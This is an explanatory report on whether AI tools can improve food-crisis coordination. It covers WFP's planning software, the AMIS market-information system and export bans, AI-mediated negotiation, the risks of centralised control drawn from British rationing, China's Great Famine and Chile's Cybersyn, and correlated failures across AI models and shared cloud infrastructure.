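### Moving food at lower cost

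The World Food Programme (WFP) uses software called SCOUT, which models its supply network and recommends what food to buy, where and when to buy it, and where to store it. WFP's West and Central Africa office used SCOUT in 2024–25 to buy more during the harvest season, when food is cheaper. WFP says SCOUT saved $2 million in 2024, by replanning stocks of a single commodity in West Africa, and $4.2 million in 2025. An older tool, Optimus, helps choose supply routes and the contents of rations. WFP credits it with saving $50 million, according to Devex's *How the World Food Programme is using AI*.

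Both figures come from WFP itself. The *Strategic Evaluation of WFP's Supply Chain Strategic Roadmap* (WFP, 2025), an independent evaluation by an outside consultancy, found that digital tools had simplified staff workloads and made delivery more efficient, but that several of the planning tools were too new for comprehensive evidence of savings. Nobody had assessed what happens when one operation uses all of them together. Some country offices found that the central tools did not meet their needs and kept their own spreadsheets, which staff had to reconcile by hand.

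Even if SCOUT's savings are accurate, the 2 million dollars reported for 2024 is only about 0.02 per cent of the 9.8 billion the agency had that year. The evaluation cites a larger saving, 67 million dollars in Ukraine, from Building Blocks. This is a shared record, not an AI system, and 65 aid organisations used it to see when another was already helping the same family. Sharing records may therefore save more than improving how each agency plans its purchases, although the Ukraine figure also comes from a group that WFP leads.

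### When information is enough, and when it isn't

Governments can fail to cooperate because they lack information or because their interests conflict. A lack of information contributed to the rice price spike of 2007–08. Supplies were abundant, but people saw wheat and maize prices soaring, assumed rice would run short too, and stocked up. Several large exporters then restricted sales, and the price rose much further. OECD's *The role of transparency in avoiding a COVID-19 induced food crisis* argues that trusted figures on rice stocks could have prevented the whole episode.

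Better figures would help less if exporters were right to fear a shortage. The table below gives invented scores for how well one exporting government does, depending on its own choice and a second exporter's. Higher scores are better.

| | The other keeps exporting | The other bans exports |
|---|---|---|
| **Good harvest:** we keep exporting | 4 | 1 |
| **Good harvest:** we ban exports | 3 | 2 |
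| **Poor harvest:** we keep exporting | 3 | 0 |
| **Poor harvest:** we ban exports | 4 | 1 |

After a good harvest, a government's best choice depends on what it expects the other government to do. If it thinks the other will keep exporting with probability *p*, exporting is worth 3*p* + 1 on average and a ban is worth *p* + 2, so exporting is better whenever *p* is above one half. Shared information can therefore change the outcome. If each government concludes from published stock figures that the other has no reason to panic, and *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, both keep exporting instead of imposing bans.

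After a poor harvest, if the other government exports with probability *p*, exporting is worth 3*p* and a ban is worth 3*p* + 1. The ban is better by one point whatever the other government does, even though both would score 3 by exporting and only 1 if both impose bans. A perfect forecast of the other's behaviour therefore does not help. A harvest forecast could make matters worse if a government that had assumed a good harvest learns from it that the harvest is poor.

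### Did shared information restrain export bans?

The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) is the best real-world test of how much shared information helps governments cooperate. The G20 group of large economies set it up in 2011 in response to the food price crises of 2007–08 and 2010. Its 28 member countries account for 80 to 90 per cent of the world's production, consumption and trade of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. Each country regularly reports its supply and demand. A secretariat drawn from ten international organisations checks the figures, filters out possible political bias, and publishes a monthly market report. When market problems seem likely, senior officials meet in a Rapid Response Forum.

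Governments have imposed fewer export restrictions since AMIS began. OECD's *Export restrictions on staple crops since 2007* (2024), which covers the period up to April 2024, finds that they used restrictions significantly more in 2007–08 than during COVID-19 or after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Denis Drechsler, who manages AMIS, wrote in Rural 21's *AMIS* (2023) that market performance in the two later crises suggests the system works. The OECD's paper on COVID-19 goes further and says that transparency stopped more countries from imposing restrictions in 2020. The OECD helps run AMIS, so both judgements come from people with a stake in it.

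The year 2020 is also a weak test because grain was plentiful and energy was cheap, so governments had less reason to restrict exports. It corresponds to a good-harvest year in the table. Some AMIS members restricted exports anyway. Russia set a quota on grain exports for April to June 2020, and exporters used it up by 26 April, which in effect stopped further sales until July.

In 2022 governments had more reason to fear a shortage, and they showed less restraint. According to the World Bank's *Why open markets matter for global food system resilience*, export restrictions that year covered 11 per cent of pre-pandemic food trade, up from 3 per cent before the pandemic. AMIS had been running for a decade by then, yet two of its members, India and Indonesia, banned exports of major foods that spring. Governments also chose outright bans more often than in the earlier crises, when export taxes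 were the most common measure.

The evidence fits the idea that information calms governments when food is plentiful and does much less when they expect shortages. It doesn't prove this, because nobody knows how many bans governments would have imposed without AMIS.

In November 2026, officials at an AMIS meeting in Geneva reported that most countries had not imposed new barriers to food trade despite the war in the Middle East, according to the WTO's *Agriculture group meeting weighs trends in global food market trade* (2026). Markets were still fairly well supplied. Earlier in the crisis, Arita and Glauber's *Will the Iran crisis lead to another round of food price spikes?* noted that the usual conditions for a price spike were absent. Restraint may become harder to maintain, since the World Bank's *Food prices climb as conflicts and El Niño tighten grain supplies* reported in November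 that grain stocks were tightening. India's rice exporters thought immediate limits on non-basmati rice were unlikely, but a 17 per cent rise in domestic prices meant limits were still possible, according to the Free Press Journal's *India's Rice Exporters Dodge Immediate Restrictions*.

### The case for AI as a negotiator

Some researchers think AI could help with conflicting interests as well as missing information. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that some uses of AI would be powerful tools against existential risk and that people should speed up their development instead of waiting for them. Some of these tools would help leaders understand a fast-moving situation and avoid a catastrophic mistake. Others would help groups with different interests work together, for example through automated negotiation between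 nations.

A later essay, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, explains why AI might succeed where diplomats struggle. A negotiation among many countries over several crops has far too many possible deals for people to examine, but software could search them quickly. A secure AI system could also use information that countries want to keep secret from each other. Suppose three rice exporters have 4, 3 and 2 million tonnes to spare, importers need 7 million, and no exporter wants to publish its figure because traders would exploit it. Each exporter could give its figure to a system that announces only that together they can meet the demand. Each would then have a reason to expect the others to keep exporting.

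The system could also draft conditional promises, under which each government agrees to export as long as the others do, and watch for violations. This monitoring would help because governments do not promptly report all their export restrictions to the World Trade Organization, according to *Price volatility, export restrictions and the need for transparency*. Software that tracked ships and customs records might notice an unreported ban within days.

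Forethought's papers present arguments rather than experiments. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran the best-known experiment with an AI mediator, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of members of the public in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

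That is good evidence that a language model can find wording that people with different views accept. But the participants gave up nothing by agreeing, whereas a minister who signs a statement on open trade may have to allow rice exports while voters queue for rice.

### What software can't supply

In the invented poor-harvest case, a ban scored one point higher than exporting. Any penalty of more than one point would reverse that, and both governments would keep exporting. An AI system could calculate the penalty and detect who owed it, but a government or an international body would have to impose it on a country that was short of food. The World Trade Organization can't reliably impose such penalties at present because its system for settling disputes is paralysed.

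An AI intermediary that receives secret figures from governments depends on those figures being honest. The Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) already has to correct for political bias in the data its members send. Satellite images can be used to check a claimed harvest, but they don't show how much rice is in a closed warehouse. A government could therefore understate its stocks to an AI system as easily as to a human official.

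A government is unlikely to share its grain figures with an AI system owned by a rival state, or by a company in that state, because the owner could inspect or alter the software. Dependence on one owner also makes the system fragile, as the 2025 shutdown of FEWS NET showed. Joint ownership would ease both problems, but governments would have to negotiate it before the crisis and without the system's help. They would also have to decide whether the system can only propose deals or can direct food itself, since directing food would put far more power in one place.

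Tools for cooperation can also help a group collude at others' expense. Forethought's *AI for civilizational sanity*, a podcast with Cotton-Barratt and his colleague Rose Hadshar, discusses whether they are more likely to enable this or healthy cooperation. In the rice example, the three exporters could use the same private exchange of figures to agree to hold back 3 million tonnes and raise the price.

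### Could early warning speed up hoarding?

A government that learns of a coming shortage before others has a strong reason to buy quietly. Even modest purchases can raise the price, because only about 10 per cent of the world's rice and 25 per cent of its wheat crosses a border in a year, according to Purdue University's *The Iran Conflict and Global Food Security*. If importers decided to store an extra 1 per cent of the world's rice, they would be trying to buy about a tenth of the rice traded that year.

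Something like this may have begun on a small scale in 2026. *Global Rice Output to Fall 9M Tonnes in 2026-27* (2026) reports that, with a strong El Niño forecast, analysts expected rice production to fall by 9 million tonnes in 2026–27. They also expected import demand to rise by 4 million tonnes, to 59.7 million, as buyers secured supplies. The extra demand is less than 1 per cent of world production but about 7 per cent of imports. Some of it probably comes from countries that expect poor harvests of their own, which is ordinary trade, not hoarding. The El Niño forecast was also public, so every importer could respond to it at the same time.

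A private AI forecast would give its owner weeks to buy grain while prices were still low. Early buying can help, because it raises prices sooner, which encourages farmers elsewhere to plant more, and it leaves more grain in storage for the worst months. But the stored grain belongs to whoever could afford both the forecast and the purchase. A poor importer such as Liberia would buy later and pay more.

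Publishing forecasts to every government at once, as the Agricultural Market Information System (AMIS) does with its market reports, would remove most of the advantage of having a better forecast than others. But governments and trading firms that have paid for a better model would lose by sharing its forecasts, and they would lose most just before a shortage, when the forecasts would help everyone else most.

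## Does putting decisions in one central system make crisis response safer?

Giving a single body control of supplies can stop regions or countries from hoarding against one another. Central control helped Britain feed itself through the Second World War, but China's central control of grain helped cause the deadliest famine on record. AI makes central control easier, but it removes only some of the causes of that famine.

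### What a centre can do that regions can't

When regions buy separately, they bid against one another. In the spring of 2020, American states competed with each other and with the federal government for masks and ventilators. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, compared it to an eBay auction with fifty states bidding. Factories could not quickly make many more ventilators, so the bidding mostly raised prices. A single buyer could have paid less and moved machines from state to state as each wave of infection passed.

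A central system may also notice connections that separate ministries miss. Liu and Renn (2025) argue in *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk* that people must understand and respond to entangled crises as a whole. In Liberia, for example, a health official thinking only about Ebola had no reason to consider how a quarantine might affect the rice harvest.

Central direction also saves time on communication. Fifty regions need 1,225 links to deal directly with one another, but only 50 to deal with a central hub. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, add that a hub is better at enforcing agreements because it can cut a region off from the whole network, while another region can withhold only its own supplies.

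British wartime rationing is the best-known success of centralized crisis response. Britain imported most of its food before the war, and once the war began, German submarines were sinking the ships that carried it. The Ministry of Food bought imports in bulk, fixed prices and began rationing in January 1940. Each household registered with a shop, and the ministry supplied the shop according to its number of registered customers. Britain had no famine. Infant mortality in England and Wales rose from 51 deaths per 1,000 births in 1939 to 60 in 1941, then fell to 46 by 1945. Rationing doesn't explain all of that fall, because wages also rose and the government expanded vaccination and the supply of cheap milk.

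The system needed little information. To supply a shop, officials had to know how many customers it had, which was much easier to find out than how hungry each customer was. Bread and potatoes stayed off the ration throughout the war, so a miner who needed more food than a clerk could eat more without asking anyone. For tinned food, the ministry gave people points to spend as they liked. It raised the number of points needed for foods that sold out and lowered it for foods that stayed on the shelf, so it could learn what people wanted from what they bought.

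Britain could also buy from North America, where harvests were good. After a global catastrophe, a food ministry might have nobody to buy from.

### Do some dangers require global enforcement?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a broader argument for central power. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds, roughly, that if technology keeps advancing, someone will eventually discover a means of destruction that civilisation as now organised can't survive. One of his examples is a biological technique that would let a single person start a pandemic that kills billions.

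Bostrom thinks the world would need two new capacities to be safe from every such discovery. Governments would have to be able to stop almost any individual from preparing an attack, which could mean watching everyone in real time. He imagines people wearing cameras and microphones, with AI alerting an officer to anything suspicious. The world would also need a way to make every government do this, because an attacker could work from any country that refused.

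*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique of the argument, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom answers that one may be enough. Nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require, and he thinks one, ten and a thousand are about equally plausible. On that assumption, halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. So the disagreement is mainly about whether a weapon that easy to use is possible, and there is little evidence either way.

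Bostrom told the student newspaper Cherwell that his paper describes what full protection would require and "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He accepts that a world government could become a single point of failure if a bad ideology captured it, but does not say whether the benefits outweigh that danger.

Bostrom's argument is about prevention, the first of the three layers of defence. Inspectors can monitor laboratories without controlling grain supplies. A person could therefore accept everything he says about engineered pathogens and still want many independent bodies to distribute food.

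### What the centre doesn't know

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek disputed other economists' belief that a planning board could be well enough informed to run an economy. The important facts, such as which lorry is half empty and which warehouse has stock to spare, are scattered among millions of people and change constantly, and many are never written down. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote him as saying that the data are never "'given' to a single mind".

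Prices pass on some of this knowledge. If a bridge collapses, bread becomes more expensive in the town beyond it. The higher price gives bakers elsewhere a reason to send bread by another road, even if they don't know about the bridge. But prices reflect only what people can pay, so a hungry family with no money has no effect on them. In the Bengal famine of 1943, many rural labourers could not afford food from regions that had a surplus. Hayek's argument is therefore a better case for local decisions than for relying on the market to feed hungry people. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, also reads it as a call for decentralisation in general.

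The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied places where many overlapping bodies made decisions. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in Indianapolis and other American cities. They found no large, centralised department that consistently outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods, but crime laboratories did benefit from size. Ostrom concluded that different tasks suit bodies of different sizes, which is an argument against both centralising every task and leaving every task to small local bodies.

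Leaving decisions to many bodies also keeps their responses varied, which makes them less likely to all fail at once. Suppose ten regions each have a 10 per cent chance, independently, of badly misjudging a crisis. On average one region fails, and the other nine can help it. A better-informed centre deciding for all ten might be wrong only 2 per cent of the time. That would cut the average number of failures from 1 to 0.2, but raise the chance of all ten failing together from one in ten billion to one in fifty. Real regions copy one another and may all use the same software, so their mistakes are much less independent and the gap in the risk of total failure is smaller.

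### How fixed quotas contributed to China's famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's Great Famine of 1959–61. The government had banned private grain markets and storage, and it stopped peasants from moving. If a village's communal kitchen ran out of food, the state was the villagers' only legal source.

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories a day per person. They estimate that preventing mass death required about 800, averaged over the whole population, including small children and the old. Food must therefore have been very unevenly distributed. Oddly, death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years.

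The paper attributes this to how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota before the harvest and aimed to take nearly everything above what the region needed for food and seed. Verifying how much a region had grown often took more than a year, so officials based quotas on harvests from two or more years earlier and did not change them when a harvest failed.

An invented example shows why the better farmland suffered more. Two regions, Plain and Hill, have equal populations, and each needs 100 tonnes of grain to avoid starvation. The government plans to leave each region 150 tonnes and send the rest to the city. Then both harvests fall by 20 per cent.

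| Tonnes of grain | Plain | Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 200 |
| Quota | 150 | 50 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 160 |
| Left after the quota | 90 | 110 |

Plain grew 50 per cent more than Hill, but only its people starve. A 20 per cent loss is 60 tonnes in Plain and 40 in Hill, all of it taken from what each region keeps. Together they have 200 tonnes left, exactly enough for everyone. Moving 10 tonnes of the quota from Plain to Hill would have prevented the famine without reducing the city's supply.

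Meng and colleagues estimated how much this mattered in China by comparing what the government would have expected each province to grow with what it probably did grow. Deaths rose with the size of the shortfall. The researchers then predicted how many people would have died if harvests had matched expectations. They attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths to the quota system.

The estimate is rough, comes from only 19 provinces, and accounts for less than half of the deaths. It also can't separate deaths caused by taking too much grain from those caused by sending relief too late, since both follow from the same ignorance about the harvest. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) studies the unrealistically high grain targets that the government gave most counties from 1958. Local officials competed to report huge harvests, and grain exports rose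 from 1.9 million tonnes in 1957 to 4.1 million in 1959.

The central government also ended the famine. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, used up 30 million tonnes of reserves and began importing more grain than it exported. Its ability to move stocks was useful, but it had begun to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after many of the deaths had occurred. In the meantime, people survived partly because officials let them grow their own sweet potatoes and sometimes ignored illegal grain trading.

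China kept roughly the same quota system afterwards but cut the state's share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent in 1965. Grain output per person later dropped by 5 to 10 per cent on several occasions, and no famine followed. Those drops were smaller than the 15 per cent fall of 1959, so they tested the system less severely. But leaving more grain in the villages probably helped, and the state could do that without better information about the harvest.

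### A telex network in a truck strike

*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011), a history of Chile's Project Cybersyn, recounts that Chile never finished the project, which is a popular example of computers making central coordination work. President Salvador Allende's government used telex machines, which send typed messages over a telephone-like network, to connect state-run factories to an office in Santiago. A computer there was meant to spot problems in the factories' figures.

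In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike against Allende. Officials set up an emergency centre and tracked shortages and transport through about 2,000 telex messages a day. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at the time, recalled that the telex network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks against a strike by 40,000 truckers.

The telex network bought the government time and a stronger bargaining position during the strike, but the computer played little part. According to *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi's notes on Medina's book, officials seem to have used neither the forecasting software nor the project's control room. The strike ended with a political deal, in which Allende brought senior generals into his cabinet.

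Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure the effect. The strike cut industrial output by about 9 per cent. Using monthly data on twenty sectors, he estimated how much the loss of trucks should have hurt each one, then compared the estimate with what happened. The four sectors the government prioritised did better than predicted, by an average of 17 points on the output index. Four sectors picked at random would show at least as large an advantage over the others about one time in ten, so the evidence for a real effect is suggestive but weak.

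The protected sectors also tended to be state-owned, have simple supply chains and get help from the army with distribution, any of which could explain some of the difference. In food and beverages, where the need for coordination was greatest, priority status gave no measurable protection. Cybersyn is therefore modest evidence that fast messages help a government direct a few simple industries in an emergency, but it doesn't support the idea that a central system can keep people fed.

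The network did get information to the government much faster. After the strike, it provided a daily report on production and transport using figures a few days old, whereas earlier economic statistics had taken about six months.

### What does AI change?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere, as when a supermarket's headquarters learns from till records what a shopkeeper once knew from experience. It also lets the centre process far more of that data.

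Their model shows how the second change matters. There are *N* local managers, and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them. Suppose that a manager's extra effort becomes λ times as valuable when headquarters directs everyone's assets together, and that a manager acting alone could achieve a fraction α of what the same effort would achieve with headquarters' help. If all the managers are alike, central control is certain to be better when

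λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten managers and α at 0.2, central control is justified only if λ, which measures the gains from coordination, is above about 2.5 when headquarters can follow five managers, or about 1.24 when it can follow all ten. The more reports headquarters can process, the smaller those gains need to be. The model is about who should own a company's assets, and nobody has measured λ for famine relief, so it shows that more processing capacity favours central control but not whether a relief agency should centralise.

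The authors also list conditions that favour local decisions. AI handles common situations better than rare ones, and people on the spot may do better in turbulent periods, when quick reactions to local information matter most. A compound global crisis is both rare and turbulent. The case for centralising with AI is therefore stronger for a supermarket chain in an ordinary year than for a government in such a crisis.

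AI could have helped with the delay in China. If officials had known the size of the 1959 harvest within weeks, they could have changed the quotas before collecting the grain. But Meng and colleagues point out that fixed quotas had an advantage, because a local official could not reduce one by lying about the harvest. Quotas that depend on current reports give officials a reason to lie. In the example of Plain and Hill, suppose the centre still needs 200 tonnes for the city but now uses the latest reports to set quotas that would leave each region the same amount of grain.

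| How the centre sets quotas | Plain keeps | Hill keeps | City gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| From past harvests | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| From current reports, all honest | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| From current reports, with Plain hiding 20 tonnes | 110 | 90 | 200 |

In the last row, Hill starves because its officials told the truth. Exaggeration also does harm. If Plain's officials reported 20 tonnes too many to win promotion, Plain would be back to 90. Chinese officials hid grain in some years and reported grain that didn't exist in others. A faster system would have acted on their false figures sooner.

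The centre could check reports against other evidence. Meng and colleagues did this decades later by estimating harvests from weather, land area, rural population and how well the land suited grain. An AI system could make a similar estimate within weeks, using satellite images as well. But the researchers warn that their method could overestimate harvests where the government had diverted land or other resources away from farming, because the weather and total land area would look the same as in a normal year. A pandemic that kept farm workers at home could mislead a model in the same way, unless someone had recorded how many people were in the fields.

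Leaders also have to believe the system's answer. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine. Mao removed him from his post, and the government ignored the warning when it set that autumn's quotas. An accurate computer forecast might have had no more effect, particularly if the officials who ran the computer remembered Peng's dismissal.

AI also can't settle whose losses count. In every row of the table, the city gets 200 tonnes because the government decided to protect it. China made a similar choice, and urban rations usually stayed above subsistence while villages starved. Software designed to minimise deaths would divide a shortage differently from software designed to prevent riots in the capital or keep the steelworks running. Once that choice is written into a program, the people it harms may struggle to find out who made it. Acemoglu argues that centralisation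 has political as well as economic costs, even when the people in charge mean well.

### Pooling supplies while leaving room to deviate

A hybrid system pools information and some supplies at the centre but lets local bodies depart from the central plan. In the example, Plain could have the right to hold back a tenth of its quota, or 15 tonnes, whenever local officials judged that people would otherwise starve. Plain would then have 105 tonnes and Hill would have 110, so both would survive even if news of the bad harvest never reached the centre.

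The city would get 185 tonnes instead of 200, or 180 if Hill also held back grain, so the centre would need a reserve to make up the difference. Regions might also abuse the right in good years, but auditors could check their claims after the emergency, when there is time to do it properly. Lower quotas, like those China adopted after the famine, would also protect the regions. But leaving 20 more tonnes in each region would reduce the city's supply by 40 tonnes every year, while the right to hold back grain would reduce it only when a region used it.

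Existing hybrids give the centre very different amounts of power. In the ASEAN Plus Three Emergency Rice Reserve, the ten South-East Asian countries then in ASEAN, together with China, Japan and South Korea, set aside 787,000 tonnes of rice for emergencies, enough to feed their populations for only about a day. Each government keeps most of its pledged rice in its own stores. This makes the scheme easy to join, but a government that feared hunger at home might not release its share.

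The European Union's rescEU scheme gives the centre more control. The EU helps pay for shared firefighting aircraft and medical supplies, member states host them, and the European Commission decides where to send them after consulting the countries involved. Each country also keeps its own emergency services. The scheme works well when forests are burning in Greece and not in Sweden, but it has the same weakness as the American water utilities' staff-sharing network.

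In 1939 Britain appointed regional commissioners to govern their regions if an invasion cut them off from London. They never had to, so nobody knows how well the plan would have worked. It is still a useful model for an AI system that relies on power and data links, because it settled in advance who would make decisions if contact with the centre was lost.

A right to deviate can also disappear without anyone formally abolishing it. Cybersyn's designers wanted a factory to have time to fix a problem before its superiors heard about it. In practice, Shalizi notes, staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and a project director at the same time. The centre already had the information, so ignoring the safeguard took no effort. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, argue more generally that pooling information makes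 it easier to centralise authority. Returning that authority to local units after an emergency may be difficult.

Local bodies therefore need some food, fuel and money under their own control, and staff who are used to making decisions, as well as permission to act. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough and what to bake. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". That may work for a chain of shops, but relief workers trained this way would struggle if the central system went down.

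Some decisions still have to bind everyone. If a district shares out its own food badly, most of the harm stays in the district, and its neighbours can help. If it lets infected travellers leave or blocks grain on its way to a hungry city, it harms people elsewhere, so a central authority has a much stronger reason to overrule it. Many cases fall in between. A district that holds back grain for its own hungry people also deprives people elsewhere, and in a global shortage there may be no reserve to replace it.

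## Can AI systems in many places fail at the same time?

Regions that control their own food and fuel can rescue one another only if they don't all make the same mistake. Suppose each of ten regions has a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous error when its AI system allocates food in a crisis. An average of 0.5 regions will fail whether they use independent systems or share one. But the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion (0.05¹⁰) with independent systems and 5 per cent with a shared one.

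Most real arrangements would fall between the two. In the middle row of the table, a tenth of each region's risk comes from a flaw that all ten share, such as an error in a common data feed.

| | Average number of failures | Chance that no region fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 0.5 | 60% | 1 in 10 trillion |
| A tenth of the risk is shared | 0.5 | 63% | 0.5% |
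| One shared system | 0.5 | 95% | 5% |

That small shared flaw makes total failure about 50 billion times as likely. The single shared system also tends to look safest for some time. After three crises, there is an 86 per cent chance that it has never failed, compared with a 21 per cent chance that none of ten independent systems has failed.

*An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) compares a hundred separate ladders with a hundred tied together. Each separate ladder has a one-in-ten chance of falling, independently of the others, so the chance that all hundred fall is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but when they do fall, they all fall together.

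Response diversity, which means using different methods for the same task, protects against a shared failure in a way that spare copies do not. Running copies of one program in ten buildings protects against a fire in one of them, but the same false harvest report could mislead every copy. If one region estimates its harvest from satellite images and another sends people to count sacks, a single false report is much less likely to mislead both.

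### When different models make the same mistake

A shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens, as Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or a more accurate algorithm available to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If both rely on their staff, the second firm often gets its own first choice, because its staff ranked the candidates independently. On average, that person is better than the algorithm's second choice.

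For some algorithms, though not near-perfect ones, this loss outweighs the gain in accuracy. Each firm still does better by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and both end up worse off. Two relief agencies choosing districts from the same ranking could have this problem, although they can share their plans, unlike rival employers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in one kind of hiring market and concludes that it doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

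Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so regions that buy from different companies could still see their systems fail at the same time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that models' errors may become more alike as the models improve.

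One way to measure this overlap is to estimate how many independent models a group is equivalent to, which is about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. On the same measure, human raters were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters.

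Other tasks give similar results. *Hidden Clones* (2026) finds that 17 image-reading models are worth fewer than three independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is closer to crisis work because it compares three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models were worth 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would be worth 1.9 to 2.5.

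A vote among models therefore helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

The most important figure for a global crisis is how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only about 2 per cent. A government that compared its models two at a time could therefore badly underestimate the chance that all of them would fail together. Because 17 problems is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

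Some of this overlap may come from the tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studied rough numerical estimates, notes that models would seem to share errors if the answer key were wrong or the questions misleading. Most of these tests used language models on exam-style questions, so the exact figures may not apply to famine forecasting. But famine models from different companies could all miss the same people, because most of them learn from the same expert hunger assessments.

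Some pairs of models seem to make nearly independent errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while another group of models had an average of 0.90. The same two companies' models had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study, so a pair that is nearly independent on one task may not be on another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that models in groups chosen for diversity were slightly less likely to give the same wrong answer, but the true effect could be zero.

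### Shared suppliers and shared sites

Systems with different models can still fail together if they rely on the same computers or supporting software. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to large organisations that people depended on. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several American states lost service.

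CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not fix computers that had already crashed and could not restart. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand over the following days. AI did not cause the outage, but an AI system running on those computers would have stopped working no matter how good its model was.

Cloud companies guard against local failures by dividing a region into availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS said six months later that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline, with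 damage in several zones.

CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that backup zones offer limited protection when an attack damages several sites in the same region. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026), and could recover their data only if they had a copy outside the lost zone.

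If the AI agents that the Emirati cabinet plans to use for federal services depended on a few local data centres, a similar attack could stop many public services during a war. Keeping copies abroad would reduce that risk, but the government would then depend on international data links and on the country hosting the copies.

### When systems react to one another

Independent systems can also cause one another to fail through a market they share. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share indexes fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. US regulators traced the crash to an investment fund's program selling futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program set its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the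 trading volume and made the fund's program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause in trading broke the loop. Researchers still disagree about how much each party contributed.

Most of those programs followed fairly simple rules. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann use a game-theoretic model to argue that AI could make crises faster and more severe. A bank that expects a shock to pass may do best by holding its assets or buying more while they are cheap. If it expects other banks to sell, it may do best by selling first. AI could help every bank reach either decision faster, so it might calm a small shock and turn a large one into a rush to sell. *AI financial crises*, a VoxEU summary of their argument, warns that stress that once unfolded over days or weeks can now unfold in minutes or hours.

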